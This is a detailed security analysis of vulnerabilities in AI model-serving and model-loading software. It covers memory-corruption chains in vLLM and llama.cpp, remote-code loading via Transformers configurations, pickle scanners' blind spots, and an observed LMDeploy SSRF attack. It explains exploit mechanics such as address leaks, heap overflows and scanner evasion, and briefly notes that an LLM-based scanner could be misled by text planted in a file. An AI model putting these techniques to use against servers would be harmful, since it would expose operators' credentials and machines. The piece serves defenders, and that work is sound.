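The takeover chain in Triton began with an error message that revealed the name of a private block of memory. In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a chain that also began with an error message, which revealed a memory address. That address made it practical to exploit a second flaw, which involved memory corruption (reading or writing outside the memory a program set aside for the data). Python code controls most of what vLLM does, and Python is supposed to prevent such mistakes.

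### Compiled code under a Python program

If a Python program tries to access the twelfth item in a list of ten, it stops with an error. A C or C++ program usually continues, and reads or overwrites whatever is in memory where the twelfth item would be. Skipping the check that the item exists saves time, which is one reason programmers use these languages for heavy computation such as decoding video or multiplying tensors, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights and intermediate results. The Python code in an inference server mostly passes data to compiled libraries written in C or C++.

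Those libraries often contain others. vLLM opens videos with OpenCV, an image-processing library. OpenCV's package included its own copy of FFmpeg, a collection of video tools. That copy could decode JPEG2000, an image format few vLLM users are likely to need. vLLM's developers had written none of the decoder, but anyone who could send a video to a vLLM server could reach it. Updating the machine's main copy of FFmpeg would not have fixed the copy inside OpenCV.

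### An overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder

The chain has the identifier CVE-2026-22778. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces the developers' advisory, traces the second flaw to how the decoder stores an image. The decoder keeps each pixel's brightness in one block of memory and the colour information in smaller blocks, because people notice fine detail in brightness more than in colour. Each colour block has half the width and half the height of the brightness block, so it needs a quarter of the space.

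A JPEG2000 file can include a table that labels these layers. The decoder followed the table without checking that each layer would fit in its block, so a file with the wrong labels made it write the brightness layer into a colour block. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, at one byte per value:

Overflow = W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H

An image of 150 by 64 pixels has 9,600 bytes of brightness data, but its colour block holds only 2,400 bytes. When the brightness data is written to the colour block, the remaining 7,200 bytes run past the end into memory that the program is using for something else. This flaw is called a heap overflow because the block is in the heap, the region from which a program takes memory as it needs it.

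The neighbouring memory may hold the address of a function that the program will call later. If the attacker replaces it with the address of a function that can run commands, the program calls that function instead. To do this, the attacker has to know where the function is in memory.

### From 4 billion guesses to 8

Operating systems try to hide this information from attackers by using address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads a program's libraries at random memory addresses each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses an address wrong usually crashes the program.

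vLLM gave away a large part of the answer. When a user sent an invalid image, the image library Pillow produced an error message that described the object it had failed to read. Python's standard description of such an object includes its memory address, and vLLM sent the whole message back to the user. The object lay at a fairly predictable distance from the system library that the attacker needed, so its address narrowed the search. According to the advisory, the number of guesses fell from 4 billion to about 8:

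4 billion ≈ 2³², or 32 bits of uncertainty

8 = 2³, or 3 bits

The leak therefore removed 29 of the 32 bits. Suppose every wrong guess crashes the server, a restart takes one minute, and the attacker repeats the leak after each restart. An attack would then take seven minutes on average, compared with about 8,000 years without the leak.

### Who was exposed

The chain affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. A default installation required no login, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that an API key would not have stopped the attack, because one route handled the request before checking the key. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* recommends that administrators who can't upgrade turn off the video model.

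That title overstates the exposure. The article's only large number is vLLM's 3 million monthly downloads, which include repeated downloads by automated systems. Many vLLM servers also run text-only models. Nobody has published a count of the servers that ran a video model on an affected version.

vLLM's developers gave the whole chain one CVE with a score of 9.8, which served security teams better than NVIDIA's separate scores for the parts of the Triton chain. They repaired both parts in version 0.14.1, by moving to a corrected release of OpenCV and by removing memory addresses from error messages.

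The second repair was incomplete. The developers had added their filter at four points in the code that imitates OpenAI's interface. Other code, including the part that imitates Anthropic's interface, still sent users the unfiltered message, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), published in June. The advisory lists every version up to 0.23.0 as affected. MLflow's path checks had similarly failed because developers had to remember to protect each new route.

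OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* gives the remaining leak a score of only 5.3. The analyst counted a low harm to confidentiality (0.22) and nothing else:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

Adding the 3.89 for an easy attack gives a score of 5.30. That seems fair as long as OpenCV is patched, because one leaked address is of little use without a way to corrupt memory. If someone finds another memory-corruption flaw in vLLM, the leak could make it much easier to exploit.

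### Tensors sent by users

vLLM had already had a flaw of that kind. Language models turn each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before they process it. vLLM can accept embeddings in place of text, as a saved PyTorch tensor. In November 2025, its developers disclosed that a malformed tensor could make the server write outside its memory.

The problem lay in sparse tensors, which save space by leaving out zeros. A row of a million numbers, only three of them nonzero, can be stored as those three values and their positions. To expand the row, PyTorch reserves a million places and writes each value at its stated position. If the file gives a position of two million, PyTorch writes the value somewhere else in the program's memory.

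PyTorch can check the positions first, but since version 2.8.0 the check has been off by default, and vLLM's developers had not turned it on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) lists vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 as affected and credits the discovery to Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team. vLLM used a PyTorch setting that limits what a pickle can do while it loads, but that setting doesn't stop a wrong position in otherwise ordinary data.

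The advisory describes a crash as the definite result and code execution only as a potential one. Its score of 8.8 assumes that an attacker with a basic account can cause high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a crash is the worst outcome, the same formula gives 6.5. The higher score is defensible even though the advisory does not demonstrate a takeover, because choosing where a value is written in memory is a substantial step toward one. Servers that also accepted images probably had the address leak too, since these two versions fall within the range that 0.14.1 later fixed.

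### llama.cpp and the empty tensor

llama.cpp is an inference program that many people run on their own laptops and workstations. Its developers write it in C and C++, so it lacks even the partial protection of a Python layer. It can also divide a model among several machines. Each helper machine then runs an optional RPC server (for remote procedure call, a request that makes another machine run a function). The main machine tells it to reserve memory, store tensors there, copy them and calculate with them.

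VulnCheck disclosed a critical flaw in this server, CVE-2026-137567, on 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that before copying a tensor, the server should confirm that the destination lies inside memory it has reserved. It skipped this bounds check if the destination tensor had zero elements. Although an empty tensor takes up no space, the server still made the copy, probably using the size of the source tensor, and an attacker could direct the data to an address outside the reserved block.

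VulnCheck says the flaw can cause a crash or code execution. The attacker needs no login, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives a CVSS version 4 score of 9.3. Faisal's figure of 9.8 is probably the version 3.1 score, since the KTransformers flaw had the same two scores. The flaw affects builds b11450 through b12657, and the developers released the fix, b12658, two days before the disclosure. By 27 November, nobody had reported an attack, and CISA had not added the flaw to its KEV catalog. People who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server don't need to worry about it.

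Address randomisation does little to protect this server, because the server gives clients memory addresses in normal operation, whereas the attacker on vLLM had to trigger an error to learn one. *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) found that the server identified each block of memory to the client by the block's real address. Rohlf proposed replacing these addresses with random identifiers that mean nothing outside the server, and warned that the handling of tensors leaked other addresses. The November attack still began by requesting a block's address from the server.

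### Why zero keeps causing trouble

Researchers have found serious memory errors in llama.cpp's RPC server since 2024. The first record below comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), the second from NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, and the third from *Llama Cpp*, vuln.today's list of the program's known flaws.

| CVE | Published | What went wrong | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42479 | August 2024 | The server trusted an address from the client | b3561 | INCIBE |
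| CVE-2026-34159 | April 2026 | It skipped all bounds checks if one field was zero | b8492 | NVD |
| CVE-2026-118375 | October 2026 | It received up to 256 kilobytes into space for one byte | b11865 | vuln.today |
| CVE-2026-137567 | November 2026 | It skipped a bounds check for an empty tensor | b12658 | Faisal |

The April and November flaws both depended on a zero, as did a less serious one from August, in which a part of a calculation numbered zero got past a check and crashed the server. Programmers often use zero to mean "nothing here", so they may skip the check for an item marked zero. That is safe only if the rest of the program also treats the item as absent. An attacker can send a zero and still supply everything else the operation needs.

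VulnCheck's *llama.cpp use after free in rpc graph recompute handler* describes a different mistake. The server could store a calculation, release the memory that the calculation referred to, and then run the calculation again. By then, an attacker could have filled that memory with other data.

llama.cpp's developers warn that the RPC server is "fragile and insecure" and should never run on an open network. Rohlf agreed that it needed substantial work first. In July 2025, the developers were no longer issuing security advisories for it, so a team that relied on advisories could have missed flaws. Their position resembles Anyscale's on Ray, but it is easier to defend, because the RPC server runs only if someone starts it. The warning helps less inside a company, where an intruder on any machine that can reach the server can attack it.

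### Flaws outside the RPC server

Users who avoid the RPC server can still be exposed to other memory errors in llama.cpp. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that researchers presented ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities, including critical memory errors, at the security conference of that name in August. The list on vuln.today also includes a January 2026 flaw in the ordinary web server, in which a request that set one number to a negative value could make the server write outside its memory.

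Several other flaws involve model files in the GGUF format. Unlike a pickle, a GGUF file can't make the loader call a function, but it can contain sizes that make the loader miscalculate how much memory to reserve. The usual cause is integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space wraps around. If the space holds values from 0 to 255, for instance, 16 × 16 comes out as 0. The loader can therefore reserve almost no memory for a huge tensor, and the program later reads or writes past the end of that memory.

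Two of the GGUF flaws from 2026 bypassed checks that the developers had added after earlier reports. All of these attacks require someone to load the attacker's file. This requirement lowers their severity scores, but it is a weak safeguard because people routinely download models from strangers. Some vLLM flaws likewise depend on a malicious model repository.

### Using up a server's memory

An attacker can also cause a denial of service by making an inference server reserve more memory than the machine has. The operating system then shuts the server down. The server never writes outside its own memory, so the attacker gains no control.

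CVE-2026-116177 lets someone without a login exhaust a vLLM server's memory with crafted images, according to *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026). The image library Pillow limits the number of pixels in an image because a small file can expand enormously when decoded. A plain white image 30,000 pixels square may take up only a few megabytes as a file, but it needs 2.7 gigabytes once decoded, at three bytes per pixel. vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL family of models changed this limit for the whole program, which made the attack possible. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 and has a severity score of 7.5.

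Ferris dates the patch to late October, but it was probably available earlier, because INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), published in August, already lists version 0.26.0 as the fix for another flaw. That flaw let a user with an account put unlimited prompts in one request, and vLLM reserved resources for each one.

Other vLLM flaws also came from limits that were missing or checked too late. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* describes a request with so many video frames that the server ran out of memory. vLLM limited audio files to 25 megabytes by default, but it read the whole upload into memory before checking the size, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026). llama.cpp had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-137057, that let a request hang its web server and use up the memory. Build b12604 fixed it.

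### Why an outage is a lesser harm

After an outage, an administrator can restart the server and block the requests that caused it. The attacker has not copied the model, read users' prompts or changed the answers, so the company does not have to replace its keys or question past results, as it would after a takeover.

An outage can still be expensive. Ferris argues that the score of 7.5 understates the problem because vLLM usually runs on costly GPU machines, which are slow to restart and may lose work in progress. One request can also affect every customer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a vLLM crash that cut off all users until someone restarted the affected process. An attacker who can resend the request can crash the process again after each restart.

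Ferris is right about the harm an outage can do, but the harm depends on who uses the server. An outage may delay a research group by an afternoon, or it may leave hospital staff without a tool they need immediately. CVSS accounts for such differences in the environmental score. Raising the base score of every vulnerability that can cause an outage would make those that allow a server takeover harder to pick out.

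However, a crash may also be a sign of an attempted takeover. On a video server running vLLM 0.14.0, an attacker guessing among eight possible memory addresses would crash the server seven times on average before taking it over. The logs might show only repeated restarts.

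## Model files and repositories that run code when loaded

Loading a downloaded model can run code on the user's machine in two ways. The weights file may be a pickle, which can call functions while it loads. The repository may also contain Python files, which run when a library imports them. In both cases, an attacker can publish a model and wait for someone to load it, without needing to connect to the victim's machine.

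Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. According to Kellas and colleagues, the hidden code in these files collected details about the machine, stole credentials or opened a remote command line for the attacker.

### Why some models come with their own code

Weights are useless without code that runs the model's calculations. If a model has a standard design, the library already contains that code, and a short configuration file supplies details such as the number of layers. A new design may include a step that no library contains, such as a new way to represent the order of words in a sentence. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that the inventors of such a step have to publish Python code for it with the weights, or every user would have to write that code themselves. The study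 covers about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites.

Hugging Face's library for loading models, Transformers, has a setting called `trust_remote_code`. If a user sets it to true, the library downloads the Python files in the model's repository and runs them with all the user's permissions. If it is false, which is the default, the library is supposed to use only its own code. vLLM uses parts of Transformers to load models and offers the same setting.

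Users cannot easily tell when "true" is safe. An attacker can copy a well-known model, add harmful code and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker who hijacks a respected developer's account can add the code to the original, and people who checked an earlier version may not check again. Many organisations therefore tell their staff to leave the setting off, but this protects them only if the software applies the setting correctly.

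### Four flaws in vLLM

vLLM's developers have had to deal with at least four flaws that let a malicious model run code despite a check meant to prevent it.

In CVE-2025-66448, a vulnerability in vLLM, the harmful code could be in a different repository from the one the user chose. A model's configuration file can contain an entry called `auto_map`, which names a Python class to use and the repository that holds it. vLLM's code for one Nemotron model type followed this entry and ran the class immediately, without checking the `trust_remote_code` setting. Someone who inspected every file in the first repository might have found no harmful code, only a reference to the second repository. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* lists version 0.11.1 as the fixed version.

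CVE-2026-22807 was broader because vLLM loaded every module named in the `auto_map` entries of a model's configuration, regardless of the setting, while working out how to run the model. This happened at server startup, before any requests were handled, so an API key would not have prevented it. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* links the fix to version 0.14.0.

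In CVE-2026-4944, vLLM's code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, hard-coded the remote-code setting to true, so vLLM would run remote code even if an administrator had explicitly refused it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises administrators to load only trusted models and to block the server's access to untrusted repositories.

CVE-2026-41523 involved activation functions, simple calculations that a model applies to its intermediate results. vLLM's security check on loading them was an `assert`, a statement that programmers use mainly to catch their own mistakes during testing. Python skips assert statements in optimised mode, so servers running in that mode loaded activation functions without the check. Optimised mode is off by default, so this flaw probably exposed fewer servers than the others. NVD published it on 22 June 2026 and lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

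### What a single check would have changed

vLLM's developers had to remember the setting every time they wrote code that loaded a class. As with MLflow's file paths, it would have been safer to put the check inside the one function that fetches code from a repository and runs it. With the setting off, that function would have stopped with an error, whichever part of vLLM had called it. This would have prevented CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807.

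To prevent the other two flaws, the function would have to read the administrator's choice directly. If it accepted the value its caller supplied, the two model families would still have supplied "true". The check would also have to be an ordinary condition, which Python keeps in every mode. The code for activation functions would have to use the same function or have an equally firm check of its own.

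The drawback of a strict check is that some models won't load until the administrator agrees to run their code. That may be why a developer hardcoded the setting to true for NemotronVL and KimiK25. But an administrator who sees an error message at least knows there is a decision to make.

### The flaw in Transformers

On 4 June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let a model's configuration file trigger remote code even when `trust_remote_code` was off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* traces it through four steps:

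1. Transformers reads the configuration file and copies almost every field into an object in memory, including fields meant only for the library's internal use.
2. One internal field selects the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each token to the others. An attacker can put the name of a repository there.
3. Transformers takes the name to mean a kernel, which is code tuned for a particular kind of processor, and downloads it from Hugging Face.
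4. Transformers imports the download, which runs the attacker's code. It can then finish loading the model as usual, so the user sees nothing wrong.

Hugging Face's developers had recognised part of the danger and made Transformers remove this internal field when saving a configuration, but not when loading one written by a stranger.

The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed it by ignoring two internal fields when reading a configuration and by requiring users to consent through `trust_remote_code` before loading any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. The consent requirement is the stronger protection because it applies however a kernel's name reaches the loader.

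Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, and about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package in the same period. It argues that the need for this package "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", since the package is common on GPU servers with valuable credentials. Those servers are attractive targets, but the requirement probably also reduced the risk a great deal, because the package had less than 1% as many downloads as the vulnerable versions. Download counts are only a rough guide to the number of machines, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

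Users had little reason to update quickly, because the release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel fixes and the CVE didn't appear until 81 days later, on 24 May. Around that time, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws is worse. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives the Transformers flaw 7.8, while Red Hat gives vLLM's fixed setting 8.8. Both scores assume that the attacker needs no account, that a user has to load the malicious model, and that the harm is high in every category. The only difference is that one analyst treated the attack as local (a factor of 0.55) and the other as coming over the network (0.85):

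Transformers: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

vLLM: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Adding the impact of 5.873 gives 7.708 and 8.708, which round up to 7.8 and 8.8. Either score is defensible, because the attacker can publish a model from anywhere but the code runs only after the victim's machine has downloaded it.

Transformers had another flaw of this kind in its code for LightGlue models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that version 5.2.0 read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file and used it in place of the user's choice when loading part of the model. An attacker could therefore allow code from a model repository to run even if the user had not permitted it.

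Attackers don't need a software flaw if users run the malicious code themselves. Pluto Security describes a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that included a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims had to start a script by hand, but the repository still reached the top of the site's trending list and drew about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It is unclear how many people ran the script.

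### How scanners read a pickle

Pickles had no equivalent of `trust_remote_code` in their early years as a model format, so users came to rely on scanners, programs that inspect a file before anyone loads it. *PickleFuzzer* describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickled models. Hugging Face runs several and shows their results beside each file.

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without executing them, then compare the functions it references with a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling uses a short list of permitted functions and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both kinds of list and reports any function on neither list as unfamiliar.

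In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (August 2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues looked systematically for what scanners miss. They tested PickleScan, ModelScan and two online services used by Hugging Face, one run by Protect AI. They found three kinds of gaps.

Scanners missed some pickles because of how they were packaged. Libraries often store a pickle inside an archive or a compressed file, and a scanner that doesn't unpack the file the way the library does will miss it. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five popular libraries could load a pickle. They tested each route with an obviously malicious pickle, and all four scanners missed it on 19 of them.

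Other gaps came from scanner errors. The researchers found nine kinds of irregular file that made scanners stop with an error, and seven of these got past all four scanners. A scanner that fails this way should at least report the file as unchecked.

The scanners' largest gap was in their lists of dangerous functions. Python and its popular libraries contain many functions that look harmless but pass their input to a dangerous one. The researchers used code analysis and a language model, then some manual work, to find 133 functions that an attacker could use. Protect AI's scanner performed best but still missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

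These results are for 2025 scanners, and Protect AI has updated its service in response. The scoring is also slightly harsh on Hugging Face's own scanner, which lists the functions in a file and leaves the user to judge unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues counted this as a miss because few users can make that judgement and people stop reading warnings that are usually false.

There is good evidence that the warnings are usually false. *DITTO* covers 8,859 recent pickle files that came from popular repositories and had Hugging Face scan results. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of the files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

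### Detection rates in July 2026

In a larger test, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, made three malicious versions of each of 1,000 harmless models. They ran five open-source tools on these 3,000 files and on another 3,000 harmless models. The tools included PyTorch's weights-only mode, which is a restricted loader, and ModelTracer, which loads a file and monitors what it does.

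| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Watching the file load | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every malicious model but also 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are of little use. ModelTracer had the best balance between detection and false alarms, but it has to run malicious code to detect it, so it is safe only on an isolated machine.

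The attacks also depended on the victim taking several steps. In one version, the victim had to install a little-known public package containing a function that the malicious pickle used. In another, the victim had to download a Python file that the pickle used, along with the model. Weights-only mode blocked all 2,000 malicious pickles, so the victim would also have had to turn it off.

The version that defeated weights-only mode required the victim to install a package from the attacker, which replaced a trusted part of Python. Weights-only mode caught only 39 of these 1,000 files. This is a real gap, but the attacker's package can also contain harmful code of its own, so the result shows the danger of following a stranger's installation instructions more than a weakness in the loader.

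### Looking at how a function is used

You can't tell whether a model file is dangerous just by checking it against a list of function names, because harmless and malicious models may use the same function. For example, many YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, use a general Python function for looking up a Python object's attributes, and attackers can use that function too.

*DITTO* describes a scanner that considers how the file uses each function. It follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, picks out the steps that matter, and asks a language model whether they look like part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all 92 and flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. (Its score of zero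 in the July study probably reflects different attacks and a different way of counting warnings about unfamiliar functions.)

The new scanner's results depend on which language model it uses. With a different model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of the missed files were demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. The scanner still detected the attack when the researchers tried this in a preliminary test, but a determined attacker would make repeated attempts.

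A warning about an unsafe model protects only people who act on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They also analysed how Python programs loaded these models and found no sign that any of the recurring code patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether someone had altered it.

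A scanner's flag is weak evidence of malice, as the 21 harmless "unsafe" files show, and a developer may have checked a model by hand before writing the code. The findings therefore don't show that thousands of projects were loading malware. But if one of the flagged models is malicious, probably nothing in the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined would stop it.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader reads the pickle as usual but blocks any function that is not on a list of permitted ones, so it does not have to recognise an attack. PyTorch introduced such a loader, called weights-only mode, in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. It mainly permits functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild its own objects.

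Weights-only mode also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,426 popular repositories they examined that offered models only as pickles (15.4%) had at least one file the mode would block. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the mode off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this for its own models, and Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does too. Users of these libraries can lose the protection without knowing it.

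Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this conflict by giving each library its own list of allowed functions. PickleBall analyses the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain and which functions rebuild them. The analysis takes about 14 seconds and only needs repeating when the library changes. If a file names a function that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and stops only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if it contains a forbidden object that the program doesn't need, such as a record of training settings.

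In a test on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked every malicious one. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, and weights-only mode loaded 62.3%. The improvement came from four libraries whose models weights-only mode could not load at all. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 15 of 51 from the newest YOLO version in the test, so YOLO users would probably go back to an unrestricted loader.

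Restricted loaders have also failed. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that let a crafted file run code even in weights-only mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* describes another flaw in the same mode, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a file corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes it to poor validation of the file's contents. A list of permitted functions doesn't protect against such errors in the loader's own code.

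An attacker might also combine several permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only mode, but they could not rule one out. A restricted loader is still a much better defence than a scanner with a list of forbidden functions, because such a list is as hard to complete as SGLang's denylist was.

### Files that hold only numbers

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by leaving functions out of the format. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file consists of a short prefix, a JSON header and the raw numbers. The header describes the tensors, and the loader uses it to find each one.

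The format is also convenient for large models because, according to PyTorch, a program can map the numbers straight from disk into memory without extra copies, or load one tensor without reading the whole file. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model*, two of the people behind the project call the move a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default.

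Safetensors protects only the weights, however. The attacks on `trust_remote_code` described above worked through configuration files and Python code, so a repository could have run an attacker's code even if all its weights were in Safetensors. A user needs both a safe weights file and a library that enforces the `trust_remote_code` setting. Loaders for numbers-only formats can also have memory errors, as the GGUF flaws in llama.cpp showed.

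### The case for keeping pickle

Pickle's flexibility lets researchers save unfinished training along with its settings and custom components, then continue later. Many older models exist only as pickles, and converting them to another format sometimes causes compatibility problems. Removing support for pickle can also break working software. When Liu and colleagues reported one of NeMo's routes to the pickle loader, NVIDIA agreed that the issue was valid but said it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable", and postponed the decision for a year.

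These are good reasons to keep pickle for private work, but weaker reasons to publish finished models in it. In the sample of pickle-only repositories, about 85% had no file that weights-only mode would refuse. Those models use little of pickle's flexibility, so their owners could probably publish the weights in Safetensors and the settings as plain text. For an older model, one person can convert the file on an isolated machine and share the result, which is safer than having thousands of people load the original. The remaining 15% or so are harder to convert, and for them a loader like PickleBall makes more sense than an immediate ban.

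Publishers of new models have largely moved away from pickle. *DITTO* examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The drop from the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues measured in March 2025 is smaller than it looks. Their figure covered popular repositories of every age, while the newer one excludes those created before July 2025. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickles by file extension alone, whereas *DITTO* checked doubtful files and excluded 580 that did not need pickle. The share among all popular repositories in 2026 is probably between the two figures, because many older models are still in use.

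## LMDeploy, LiteLLM and Hugging Face: flaws used in real attacks

Many AI servers open web addresses and data files that strangers send them. In 2026, attackers used this to reach machines and secrets behind the servers.

### An image address that leads inside

LMDeploy can serve vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A user can include a picture by giving its web address, and the server downloads it for the model. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy would try to download from any web address at all. This flaw, CVE-2026-33626, is a server-side request forgery, like the one Bishop Fox found in Ray. It works because the server can reach places that an outsider can't:

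1. The attacker sends an ordinary question, but the image address leads to a service on the server's own machine or private network.
2. The firewall lets the question in, since the server is there to answer questions.
3. The server requests the address. Internal services often require no password, because their administrators expect only neighbouring machines to contact them.
4. The server tries to read the reply as a picture and fails. The attacker may get back part of the reply or only an error message.

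Even error messages can help an attacker work out which services are running behind the firewall. If nothing is running at an address, the connection fails, but a database that receives an unexpected request usually sends something back.

The most valuable target is usually the internal address for cloud credentials, as in Bishop Fox's test. GPU servers often have broad permissions, including access to stored models and training data. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5, which does not account for what an attacker might later do with stolen credentials.

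### Ten requests to a decoy

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) is the original account of the first recorded attack. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks on cloud systems, set up a honeypot running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy shortly after the advisory came out. At 03:35 UTC on 22 April, a request arrived from an IP address in Hong Kong, and nine more followed within nine minutes.

The attacker first tried the address for cloud credentials, then a port normally used by Redis, a database that inference servers often use to store recent prompts. The third request pointed to a public service that records incoming connections, which would have shown the attacker whether the server could reach the internet. The attacker then fetched LMDeploy's list of available requests and tried one that disconnects machines in a disaggregated-serving group. Disaggregated serving is also the feature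 that contained LMDeploy's pickle flaw. In the last three requests, sent within 36 seconds, the attacker looked for other services on the same machine.

Sysdig takes the disconnection attempt as a sign that the attacker understood how LMDeploy divides its work. This probably overstates the attacker's knowledge, since the attacker had just downloaded the list of requests and the attempt didn't name a machine to disconnect.

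A single decoy can show that somebody had turned the advisory into an attack by a certain time, but not whether any real server had its credentials stolen or how many other people were trying. Sysdig found no public attack code, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory, which identified the vulnerable file and the missing check. The Hong Kong address may have been a rented machine or a relay, and ten requests are too few to rule out a curious researcher.

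The widely repeated figure of less than 13 hours depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Date and time (UTC) | Time until the recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on LMDeploy's own project page | 18 April, 15:09 | 3 days 12 hours |
| Entry in NVD | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours |
| GitHub's main advisory list | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig starts counting when a flaw appears on the main list, because project notices are hard to search and someone has to watch each project separately. This is reasonable for security teams that rely on the list, but a team that followed LMDeploy directly had almost seven times as long to respond. Attackers could also have read the project's notice that early, and a decoy set up later has no record of what they did in the meantime.

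Sysdig also argues that language models are shortening these times, because attackers can use a detailed advisory as a prompt for writing an attack. This may well be true in general, but the LMDeploy attack is weak evidence for it, since the attacker only had to put a different address into a normal request.

### Blocking the internal addresses

Version 0.12.3 checks each image address and refuses those that lead to the machine itself or to a private network. As with file paths, the check works only if the program then uses exactly what it tested. If it looks up a site's IP address once for the check and again for the download, an attacker can change the answer in between, as in DNS rebinding. A public page can also redirect the server to an internal one, so the program has to check every redirect.

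A second defence is the newer version of Amazon's credential service, which requires a program to first obtain a token using a type of request that LMDeploy's image loader could not send. This helps only if an administrator turns off the older version. Sysdig considers it the most worthwhile single step against this kind of flaw, although it protects only the credentials and not a database on the same machine.

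Sysdig also recommends letting an inference server make outgoing connections only to model storage and logging. This is harder for a company whose customers send links to pictures, because the server has to download them. The company could instead download the pictures on a separate machine that has no credentials and no access to the internal network.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

A company may use one provider's model to write code and another's to answer emails. Each provider issues its own API key and may have its own request format. An AI gateway such as LiteLLM is a server between the company's programs and the providers. The programs send it requests in one format, and it forwards each one with the right provider's key.

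The gateway also issues virtual keys, which work only at the gateway. An administrator can give each team a virtual key with a spending limit and cancel it without affecting other teams. This is safer than copying the provider keys into dozens of programs, but the gateway still needs all of those keys. It may also hold a master key for administrators and the password to the database of virtual keys. An intruder who takes over the gateway can therefore steal the company's access to every provider.

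### How testing a tool became running a command

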